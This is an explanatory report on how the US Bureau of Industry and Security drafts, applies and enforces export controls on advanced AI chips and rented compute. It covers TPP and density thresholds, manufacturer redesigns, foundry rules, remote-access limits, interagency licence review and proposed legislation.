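# Government technical capacity for enforcing semiconductor and AI compute export controls

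## Who runs chip export controls and why the work needs engineers

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. Most American goods can be exported without permission, but some require a licence, which the government can refuse or grant with conditions. The United States controls advanced AI chips because they are "dual-use", meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) that AI running on such chips can help with medical diagnosis and can also model nuclear explosions.

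The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs chip export controls. Its chip rules depend on quantities such as the number of operations a chip performs per second and the bit length of each operation. The people who draft the rules, apply them, and prove violations therefore need to understand chips.

### The statute and the regulations

Congress set up the present system in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), part of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) title. ECRA directs the President to control exports, but only as far as national security and foreign policy require. The Secretary of Commerce does this for the President, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary must require licences, appoint technical advisory committees, and keep one list of controlled items and another of foreign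 persons and end uses that threaten the United States. The Secretary must also have a way to tell a particular person "by specific notice" that an export needs a licence, and so can impose a new requirement on one company by letter without changing the published rules.

In the Department of Commerce's internal order *DOO 10-16* (2022), the Secretary delegated nearly all of this authority to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, but kept the right to direct the Under Secretary on policy.

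ECRA contains no performance limits for chips. BIS supplies those in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter works through the EAR in roughly the order that BIS gives in a guide for foreign companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a reexport?*:

1. **Item.** The exporter finds the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code that shows which controls apply and why. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090 or one of several related codes. Goods that are subject to the EAR but absent from the control list get the label EAR99, which covers a great many ordinary consumer and industrial products.
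2. **Destination.** The exporter checks the reasons for control against a chart of countries. For chips the group that matters most is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.
3. **End user and end use.** The end user is the party that finally receives and uses the item. A glossary from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock (UALR) adds that a forwarding agent or other intermediary does not count, though the purchaser may. The end use is what that party does with the item. Either can trigger a licence requirement even where the destination alone would not, for instance when the buyer is on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses.
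4. **Licence.** If any of these steps produces a licence requirement, the exporter looks for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions attached. If none fits, the exporter applies to BIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* definition covers not only shipping or transmitting an item out of the country but also releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip-design documents to a colleague on a work visa has exported them to the colleague's country.

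The controls still apply after an item leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. A Malaysian company may therefore need an American licence to sell an American server to a firm in Thailand, or to hand it to a new operator in Malaysia.

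The EAR can also cover goods made outside the United States. It covers some because they contain controlled American content, usually when that content exceeds 25 per cent of their value (10 per cent for a few destinations). It covers others because a foreign plant made them with specified American technology, software or equipment. This second rule, called the "foreign direct product" rule, is the one that matters for AI chips because Taiwanese and other foreign factories make so many of them. BIS applies it to advanced chips bound for anywhere in the world.

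### Inside the bureau

Two units carry out the functions of the Bureau of Industry and Security that directly affect the public: Export Administration and Export Enforcement.

Export Administration drafts the rules and decides licence applications, and most of the bureau's engineers work there. The Department of Commerce's *Bureau of Industry and Security* (2017), an order that divides up the bureau's duties, assigns the writing of regulations to one office, Exporter Services, and technical casework to separate licensing offices. That casework includes classifying items, deciding applications, issuing advisory opinions and making licence determinations, which are formal findings on whether an item needed a licence. The bureau has since renamed and regrouped some of these offices. Its *BIS leadership and offices* page lists an Office of National Security Controls, which handles national security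 controls, and an Office of Technology Evaluation, which studies whether controls work and whether foreign suppliers sell equivalent items.

Export Enforcement investigates violations. Its special agents are sworn federal officers who can make arrests, execute search warrants and seize goods. Its analysts research foreign buyers, advise the licensing offices on whether a buyer is credible, and start the checks that officials make abroad before a licence is issued and after goods are shipped. In turn, an agent who suspects that a company shipped a controlled chip without permission needs a licence determination from Export Administration's engineers before a prosecutor has much of a case.

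The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review licence applications alongside BIS. They also serve with BIS on the committees that settle disagreements and amend the Entity List.

### The rules so far

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad chip rule on 7 October 2022, revised it with two more on 17 October 2023, and made further updates in April and September 2024. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and added new controls on overseas data centres. Following an executive order on the term, that document uses "SI", for super intelligence,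 where earlier rules used "AI".

According to GAO, Commerce alone drafted the 2022 and 2023 rules, and seven departments reviewed the text. But Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the November 2026 rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". It is not clear from the announcement who worked out the technical provisions. The published rule still directs technical questions to the head of BIS's AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division, so the bureau's specialists have to explain the text whoever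 wrote it.

### A server bound for Malaysia

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers with AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia. Deciding whether the sale needs a licence, and whether BIS should grant one, requires several facts that are not on the invoice.

Part of the work is determining what a chip can do. The regulation's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the operation, and a chip's classification depends partly on its TPP. BIS and an industry association told GAO that companies had redesigned chips to perform slightly below the limits, so the cases that reach BIS can be close. GAO also recorded a private-sector complaint that the rules were so complex that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. The private sector bears the cost of the rules and has reason to want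 simpler ones, but BIS itself later rewrote one ECCN to simplify the performance calculation, which suggests that the difficulty was real.

Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on who ultimately controls the buyer, which may be a company several layers of ownership away. Since 19 November 2026, sales of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion in those countries too high. This requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files the required reports. If the ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, the sale needed a licence even before the new rule. Identifying that parent takes corporate records and intelligence more than engineering, and Export Enforcement's analysts do this kind of work.

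The hardest thing to establish is probably what the computing power will be used for. Data centres usually rent out their machines, so a customer in Shanghai can train a model on chips that stay in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule addresses this with a control on end use that applies to data centres in every country, including American-owned ones. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is equivalent to 800 chips rated at 15,000 TPP each, or a hundred servers with eight such chips each.

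The count extends beyond a single building to "linked data centers", which are facilities networked so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Whether a site in Malaysia and another in Indonesia are linked in this sense depends on their network architecture, so a lawyer could not settle it from the contract.

BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. But a company can train a recommender and a large language model on the same hardware. An official checking whether a Chinese social media company's rented cluster qualifies for the exemption has to understand what the two kinds of work look like from outside, and what evidence the data centre could produce to tell them apart.

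The answer can change after the sale. If the Malaysian operator starts with local customers and a year later rents most of its capacity to a Chinese firm, the servers' end use has changed even though they are in the same place. The new rule requires a separate licence for that change, and the data centre's owner or operator can be responsible for getting it, even if that company had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

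### Two problems

Government staff have to be able to answer questions like these in each application and case, often against companies whose engineers know the product far better. That makes staffing a central problem for the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS had last planned its workforce bureau-wide in 2016 and had no long-term plan for staffing its growing workload. Commerce agreed that it should make one, but in May 2026 it told GAO that it had no progress to report.

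The other problem is knowing what the rule is. Congress wrote into ECRA that effective export controls require "a clear understanding both inside and outside the United States Government" of which items they cover. For AI chips, though, the operative rule has at times been a letter to one company, a guidance note, a press release or a remark by the President, and the codified text has lagged behind or contradicted it. In April 2026, the EAR still contained provisions of the AI Diffusion Rule, eleven months after BIS announced that it would not enforce them.

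## Turning chip performance into legal thresholds

To control a chip by its performance, BIS needs a property that engineers can measure, a definition that gives everyone the same number, and a limit. It chose arithmetic speed as the main property because training or running a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. It has also used the speed of memory and of the links between chips, silicon area, and transistor counts, sometimes after a manufacturer had built a chip that the previous test did not cover.

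### Total processing performance and performance density

The definitions date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the main chip rule of October 2023, and appear in technical notes to ECCN 3A090. They start from the multiply-accumulate, a step in which a processor multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The formula is:

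TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the "teraflops" or "TOPS" figure the manufacturer advertises. The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication.

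Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. Many chips do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so without the adjustment a manufacturer could change the result by choosing which figure to quote. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, the same as a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

If a chip supports several formats that give different TPPs, the highest one counts. If it contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. The notes also specify using the speed for "dense" matrices. Nvidia's datasheets often lead with a "sparse" figure, which assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because one input is zero. An exporter who uses that figure calculates twice the correct TPP.

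Performance density is TPP divided by "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward this area, which in practice means dies made with fairly modern manufacturing processes. A designer therefore cannot lower the performance density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

BIS added performance density because a limit on TPP alone would let buyers get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. Nvidia's L4, a small card for running AI models, does about 121 teraflops at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 1,936, far below the 4,800 limit. But its die is only about 294 square millimetres, so its performance density is 6.6, high enough to be controlled.

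| Part of ECCN 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

A chip needs to meet only one of these tests. Exporters of the weaker data-centre chips in 3A090.b can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. They notify BIS, which, according to GAO, tells them within 25 days whether the sale needs a licence.

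A chip with a TPP below 4,800 also falls outside these tests if it is not "designed or marketed" for data centres. Laboratory measurements cannot establish this, so the classification of a mid-range graphics card can depend on the manufacturer's marketing material.

### Working out the numbers for five chips

The table below uses Nvidia's published specifications and dense speeds. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres and the H100's 814. The H800, H20 and H200 are variants of the H100 and are assumed to have the same die size. Nvidia describes the B200, from its Blackwell generation, as two dies of about the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print, roughly 858 square millimetres each, so its calculated density is a minimum.

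| Chip | Teraflops at 16 bits | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result under the October 2023 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Misses every test |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
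| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | At least 21 | 1,800 | 8,000 | 3A090.a |

The A100 exceeds the 4,800 TPP limit by 4 per cent. The H20 is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 limit, which is probably not a coincidence. The H20's large die also helps keep it outside 3A090.b. If it had the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, its performance density would reach 3.2 and 3A090.b would apply.

### Two rounds of redesign

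The original test, in the October 2022 rule, controlled a chip if its speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100's links run at exactly that rate. The test included link speed because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must constantly swap partial results, and slow links leave expensive processors idle.

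The controls covered only chips that met both parts of the threshold, so a manufacturer could avoid them by lowering a chip's performance on either one. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023 with the same link speed. It kept the H100's full speed at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic used for AI, which was more than three times the processing threshold of 4,800.

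The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 H800s despite their slower links. Its technical report (2024) describes how its engineers overlapped communication with computation to hide the delays.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and introduced a performance density threshold, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. The new test did not cover link speed or memory speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its links run at the full 900 gigabytes per second and its memory is faster than the H100's.

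Memory bandwidth matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole model at most about 57 times a second, compared with about 48 for an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes per second. The H20 may therefore be faster for a single user. Its advantage shrinks when a server handles many users together, because each reading of the parameters then serves all of them and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Training also depends mostly on arithmetic, at which the H20 is much worse.

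The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, to its controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers only memory sold separately. Memory packaged with a processor is classified with the processor, and the test for processors still did not include memory bandwidth. A Chinese chipmaker therefore could not buy the memory without a licence, but a Chinese cloud company could buy Nvidia's H20 processors with the memory inside. BIS did not close this gap until April 2025, when it sent Nvidia a letter.

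Technical advisers could probably have foreseen the first gap from the text of the 2022 rule. An engineer who asked which of the two numbers a designer would rather reduce would have arrived at something like the A800. GAO reports that BIS started drafting in spring 2022, took technical help from semiconductor specialists at the Department of Energy, and consulted an advisory committee with members from industry. GAO does not report what they advised about link speed, so somebody may have raised the problem and BIS may have accepted it to keep the control narrow.

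The second gap, the lack of a limit on memory bandwidth, was harder to judge. Memory's importance was public knowledge, and *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope et al., Google, 2022) had analysed it eleven months before the revised rule. An additional limit of 3,000 gigabytes per second, for example, would have covered the H20 but not gaming cards, the fastest of which then had about 1,000. But policy in 2023 centred on training. Models that reason at length before they answer, and so need far more computing power to run, appeared about a year later. A good adviser could have pointed out the gap in 2023 but would have struggled to show how much it would matter.

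The people who know most about questions like this often work for the companies that sell the chips, and those companies gain when their employees notice a gap in a rule that BIS has missed. BIS therefore needs its own engineers to test each draft rule by trying to design a product that avoids its restrictions.

### Limits that fit existing products

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, added memory bandwidth to the published rules for processors. It did not change the 3A090 thresholds. Under the rule, BIS reviews some license applications to ship controlled chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. A chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth, the speed of its main memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

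The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits. BIS gave AMD's MI325X as a second example of a qualifying chip. AMD's specifications list memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and about 1,307 teraflops at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, within half a per cent of the limit. It looks as though someone chose the products first and then set the limit just above them, though the rule does not explain how BIS arrived at 21,000.

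Two conditions also make it difficult to repeat the redesigns of 2022 and 2023. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer ships to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its shipment limit would be zero.

Applicants must report the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any change in its specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must then test a sample from every shipment. BIS has moved part of the measuring to private firms, but it still needs staff who can judge whether a laboratory's results are plausible.

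### Counting transistors at the foundry

All the tests so far require a finished chip with known specifications. A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, produces dies from a customer's layout. It may not know what the customer will combine them with or how fast the finished product will run. In October 2024, news outlets reported that a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had been found in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List.

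Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shifted the burden of proof to the foundry. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced a presumption that any logic chip made with a process of about 16 nanometres or below falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. The foundry can, for example, rebut this presumption by showing that the design comes from a company that BIS has approved or that qualifies as authorised under the rule, or by using a count of the chip's transistors.

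The foundry estimates the number of transistors in the finished package, roughly by multiplying the typical transistor density of its process by the area of the dies. If the total is below 30 billion, and the foundry itself or an approved packaging company attests to this, the presumption no longer applies. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS evidently expected transistor counts in ordinary chips to keep growing and wrote the higher limits into the rule in advance, which it had not done for TPP.

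A transistor count is a crude proxy for performance, but the foundry can work it out from its own records. The A100 has 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, so the limit covers large AI processors. It also covers Apple's M2 Max, a laptop processor with 67 billion, which is one reason the rule needs a list of trusted designers. A customer can lie about a chip's purpose or claim that some of its functions are disabled, but the foundry still knows the size of the die.

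The November 2026 rule narrowed these routes. According to Morrison Foerster, those still open to an unapproved designer now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. Some cases that a foundry used to settle with a count will now probably go to BIS engineers as licence applications.

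### Measuring rented computing power

The November 2026 rule also extended performance limits from chips to data centres. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule works around that position by requiring a licence for the hardware if the exporter has "knowledge" that a data centre will serve companies from Macau or a D:5 country above the rule's threshold. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

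The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, and anything above it counts as "significant" computing power under the rule. The EAR already used aggregate TPP in licence applications. Applicants had to add up the TPP of each chip, according to the version that CustomsMobile, a website that republishes the regulations, showed in August 2026. By that method, 758 H200s or 334 B200s would exceed the threshold.

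DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s comes to about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but the total also depends on how long the customer uses it. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours for the full training of DeepSeek-V3. On 757 H800s, just under the limit, the same work would take about five months if it scaled evenly. The rule would therefore slow a project of that size but not prevent it. Frontier models in late 2026 need far more computing power, so the limit constrains them much more.

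According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access control covers items in 3A090 (except separately sold memory) and 4A090, along with related entries for products that contain such chips. A chip that falls outside 3A090 is not on that list, so the control appears to have the same gap that allowed the H20. But the rule is stricter than usual in dropping the normal allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American content, so a controlled chip remains covered when it is built into a foreign server.

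The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers. They must find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls any part of the customer, even through intermediaries. This check is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on the location of a headquarters or ultimate parent. A Singaporean customer with a Chinese minority shareholder may not trigger the licence requirement, but the data centre must still find out about the shareholder. To apply the threshold, the operator also has to know how much capacity all such customers use in total, and whether its sites share work closely enough to count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping these customers' computing power separate from everyone else's.

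The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on what the software is for. BIS exempts them because they "do not pose the same national security threat". An older recommender is fairly easy to recognise from its workload, which involves many lookups in enormous tables and comparatively little arithmetic. Newer ones are harder to recognise. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by Zhai and colleagues at Meta, describes a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that learns from sequences of user actions much as a language model learns from text. Technical measurements alone probably could not distinguish a cluster training such a system from one training a language model, so an operator would have to look at the customer's data and code or rely on the customer's word.

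### Who does the work, and what industry made of it

Each rule names the BIS staff who answer questions about it. The January 2026 rule refers technical questions on Category 3, the electronics section of the control list, to Carlos Monroy. The November 2026 rule refers technical questions to Patrick McCartney, director of the AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division, and general questions to Timothy Mooney in the Regulatory Policy Division. This divides the work between people who know what a provision measures and people who know how it fits into the EAR. Questions from a worldwide industry start with a handful of named officials, though the published contacts reveal little about how many engineers support them.

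GAO's 2024 audit is the best account of how companies coped with the first three chip rules. GAO analysed BIS's summaries of 145 public comments and interviewed four chip companies, two industry associations and an outside lawyer. It sorted the complaints into ten categories. Some complaints concerned definitions, such as whether an appliance counted as a "computer". Others concerned the supply chain. One company with a factory in China had trouble getting its suppliers to understand what they were allowed to ship, and some firms stopped exporting until they had worked out what the rules meant.

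Several complaints arose from the timing of public comment. BIS issued all three as "interim final" rules, which it can enforce before the public comments. It did so because advance notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips, but this means outside engineers find the mistakes only once the rule applies. BIS issued the foundry rule the same way, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) came eight weeks after the rule was published.

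BIS responded by simplifying the performance calculation, clarifying that the 2022 rule was not meant to cover telecommunications equipment such as internet routers, posting answers to frequent questions, and creating three licence exceptions. In March 2024 it issued a rule correcting and clarifying the two from October 2023. The law firm Akin Gump summarised the March rule in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*. Some of the companies told GAO that BIS had got better at clarifying its rules over time, though they still wanted faster answers to questions of interpretation.

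The evidence is limited because seven interviews are a small sample, the companies have a commercial interest in looser controls, and GAO did not assess whether the rules achieved their purpose. Companies also asked BIS to be more "surgical" in choosing what to control while complaining that the rules were too complex. These complaints conflict because a more precise control usually needs more parameters and exceptions.

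### Fixed limits or expert judgement

Instead of numerical thresholds, BIS could have written a broader standard, such as a licence requirement for any chip "suitable for training or running advanced AI models". It would have covered both the A800 and the H20. But exporters could not have classified their own products with any confidence, and BIS engineers would have had to judge hundreds of chips one at a time. Violations would also have been harder to prosecute, because it is much easier to prove that a defendant shipped a chip with a TPP above 4,800 than that the defendant should have recognised the chip as suitable for advanced AI.

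Fixed limits save expert labour in routine cases, but experts must first set the limits, anticipating how chip designers will respond, and then revise them whenever the technology changes. When expertise is short, gaps in the rules stay open, as the link-speed gap in the October 2022 rule did for twelve months and the memory gap in the October 2023 rule did for eighteen.

The Notified Advanced Computing exception is a sensible compromise between numerical thresholds and case-by-case review. Numbers define a band of chips near the limit, and BIS staff review proposed exports of those chips individually. GAO counted 66 applications between October 2023, when the exception began, and GAO's audit a year later, a volume that a small team could handle. A broader band that included memory bandwidth among its criteria would probably have led an engineer to review the H20 before the first shipment.

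The November 2026 rule gives the same staff more work. Applying its threshold, which looks like a fixed limit, requires a separate judgement about each data centre's links, ownership and use.

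## How a licence application is reviewed

Suppose the American company with a buyer in Malaysia now applies for a licence to sell 64 servers, each containing eight H200s, to a data-centre operator that will rent some of them to a company in Shanghai. *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 90 calendar days from registering the application to decide it or refer it to the President. Executive Order 12981, signed by President Clinton in 1995, divides those days among BIS, the other departments and a series of committees.

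### The licensing officer's check

The company files through BIS's online application system, the Simplified Network Application Process Redesign (SNAP-R). It enters the classification, quantity and value of the servers, names everyone involved in the sale, describes the end use, and attaches technical specifications. A licensing officer, often an engineer, then has nine days to ask for missing information, return the application, decide it, or refer it to other departments.

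The officer checks the classification first. This is easy for an H200, whose TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, but harder for a new chip whose only performance figures come from the applicant. An engineer can test those figures by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each completes per clock cycle and by the clock speed. If the result is well above the stated performance, the applicant needs to explain the discrepancy.

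Checking the stated use takes more judgement. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 64 of them need roughly 650 kilowatts before cooling. If the Malaysian site has a 200-kilowatt supply, the servers are probably going somewhere else. If the operator says it will host small chatbots for local firms but connects all 64 servers with the fast links used in training, the officer should ask why, as there may be a good reason.

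The officer also has to check what chips the Shanghai company already uses at linked sites, because the specifications of the new servers won't show this. The shipment's 512 chips come to about 8.1 million TPP, below the 12 million threshold for serving Chinese customers. But if the company already rents 250 H200s at a linked site, giving it all 512 new chips would take the total over the threshold.

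The officer can learn about the buyer from a bona fides information report, in which BIS analysts assess the risk that a foreign company will misuse or divert the goods. A China analyst on loan from the State Department wrote such reports in BIS's enforcement office in 2021 and 2022, according to a résumé published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The 90-day clock stops while officials abroad check the buyer.

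The applicant's engineers may be the only people who can explain an unusual configuration. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that in March 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, said communication with outsiders should be "very cabined-in". He still allowed staff to discuss the details of pending applications with the companies that had filed them.

### What the other departments can see

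Defense, Energy and State have 30 days from referral to make a recommendation, and a department that does not respond in that time is treated as having no objection. They may review any application but can tell BIS that they do not need to see certain types. Formally, Energy is mainly concerned with nuclear proliferation, while Defense and State both cover regional stability, one of the grounds on which BIS controls AI chips. In the Malaysian case, a Defense engineer might ask what military work 512 H200s could support, and a State official might ask whether Malaysia would let Americans inspect the site.

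Their answers depend on what BIS shows them, and GAO found in its June 2025 audit that relevant information was spread across several systems. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system called CUESS. The other departments receive them through USXPORTS, a classified system that Defense runs. The bona fides reports are on a classified SharePoint site that only a few Defense and Energy staff can open, and adding more people takes time. Because BIS does not copy the reports into USXPORTS, an Energy reviewer might never learn that there was one on the Malaysian operator.

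Some officials told GAO that they had at times recommended denying an application to start the dispute process, in which BIS shares more information. A recorded objection may therefore be an attempt to get more information, and a count of disputes would overstate how often the departments really disagree.

BIS acknowledged that no single system holds everything reviewers need. It said that it would help to pass documents from CUESS to USXPORTS and to give all reviewers access to a classified portal, but that Defense was responsible for adding functions to USXPORTS. Defense officials replied that USXPORTS was supposed to be every department's official database and that BIS did not use it that way. BIS had asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to begin modernising its systems, but Congress kept its funding at the 2024 level.

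ECRA calls for "seamless access to and sharing of export control information" among the national security agencies, and this arrangement clearly falls short. The extent of the harm is less certain, since GAO relied largely on interviews with the reviewing departments and did not identify a licence that BIS wrongly approved because somebody missed a report.

### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

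Each control has a licensing policy that sets the officer's starting point. Under a presumption of denial, the officer refuses the application unless the applicant gives a strong enough reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, there is no default, and the officer weighs the item, the parties, the end use and the risk of diversion. If the Malaysian operator described its customers only as "regional enterprises", an officer applying a presumption of denial could refuse on that ground alone, while an officer reviewing case by case would be more likely to ask who the customers were.

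Regulators can still approve an application under a presumption of denial, and case-by-case review can be strict. The January 2026 rule for chips such as the H200 combines case-by-case review with performance limits, laboratory tests and a cap on shipments. Kessler confirmed in July 2026 that Chinese firms had bought some H200s, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

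According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS for a time in the first Trump administration, has complained that case-by-case reviews historically end in approval more than 90 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because high approval rates are normal (BIS approved 85 per cent of all applications in fiscal 2023) and because companies tend not to apply when they expect a refusal. The review standard therefore affects which applications companies submit as well as how officers decide them.

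An applicant can't learn from either label what evidence would be enough. In June 2026 Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed a partial remedy in an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (McCaul, 2026) would give BIS 90 days after enactment to publish the "standards and factors" that licensing officers should consider under a presumption of denial. Two congressional committees would see them a week before publication.

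The amendment does not define the presumption or specify how strong a case must be to overcome it. BIS could comply with a list as general as "national security, foreign policy and risk of diversion". *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), from McCaul's office, says that the bill on which the amendment is based would "enforce" a presumption of denial for sensitive technology, but the amendment only requires publication. A detailed list would help honest applicants prepare and make it easier to see when BIS had departed from its own policy, but it would also show dishonest applicants what to claim.

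The amendment also covers the "is informed" letters that BIS sends to individual companies. Licences under such a letter would have to go through the ordinary interagency process. The letter would lapse 60 days after BIS granted a licence under it, unless BIS published the letter or a regulation setting out its terms. A letter under which BIS granted no licences could therefore stay secret indefinitely. The amendment would not require the departments to review a letter before BIS sent it. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that no such review was required for a letter that had temporarily imposed export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, according to S&P Global (2026).

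McCaul would also require eight technical advisory committees, including one on computing, to meet at least every 120 days and assess developments in their fields every year. BIS would have to review its January 2025 foundry rule and report to Congress on whether the rule was working as intended.

The proposal had support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the underlying bill, H.R. 8284, by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to LegiList's *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat then introduced a version in the Senate, as Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) reported. The House passed its defence bill in July while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).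 It is unclear whether the House defence bill included McCaul's amendment.

### When the departments disagree

If Defense wants to refuse the Malaysian sale and BIS wants to approve it, the case goes to the Operating Committee and can go up from there:

| Stage | Who decides | Time to decide | Time to appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce | 14 days on average | 5 days |
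| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Senior officials of the four departments, by majority | 11 days | 5 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | The Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, by majority | 11 days | 5 days |
| President | The President | No fixed limit | None |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Operating Committee (OC)* page gives the periods for the Operating Committee, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2006) gives those for the Advisory Committee. Together with nine days for BIS's initial check and 30 for the other departments, these periods add up to 90 days.

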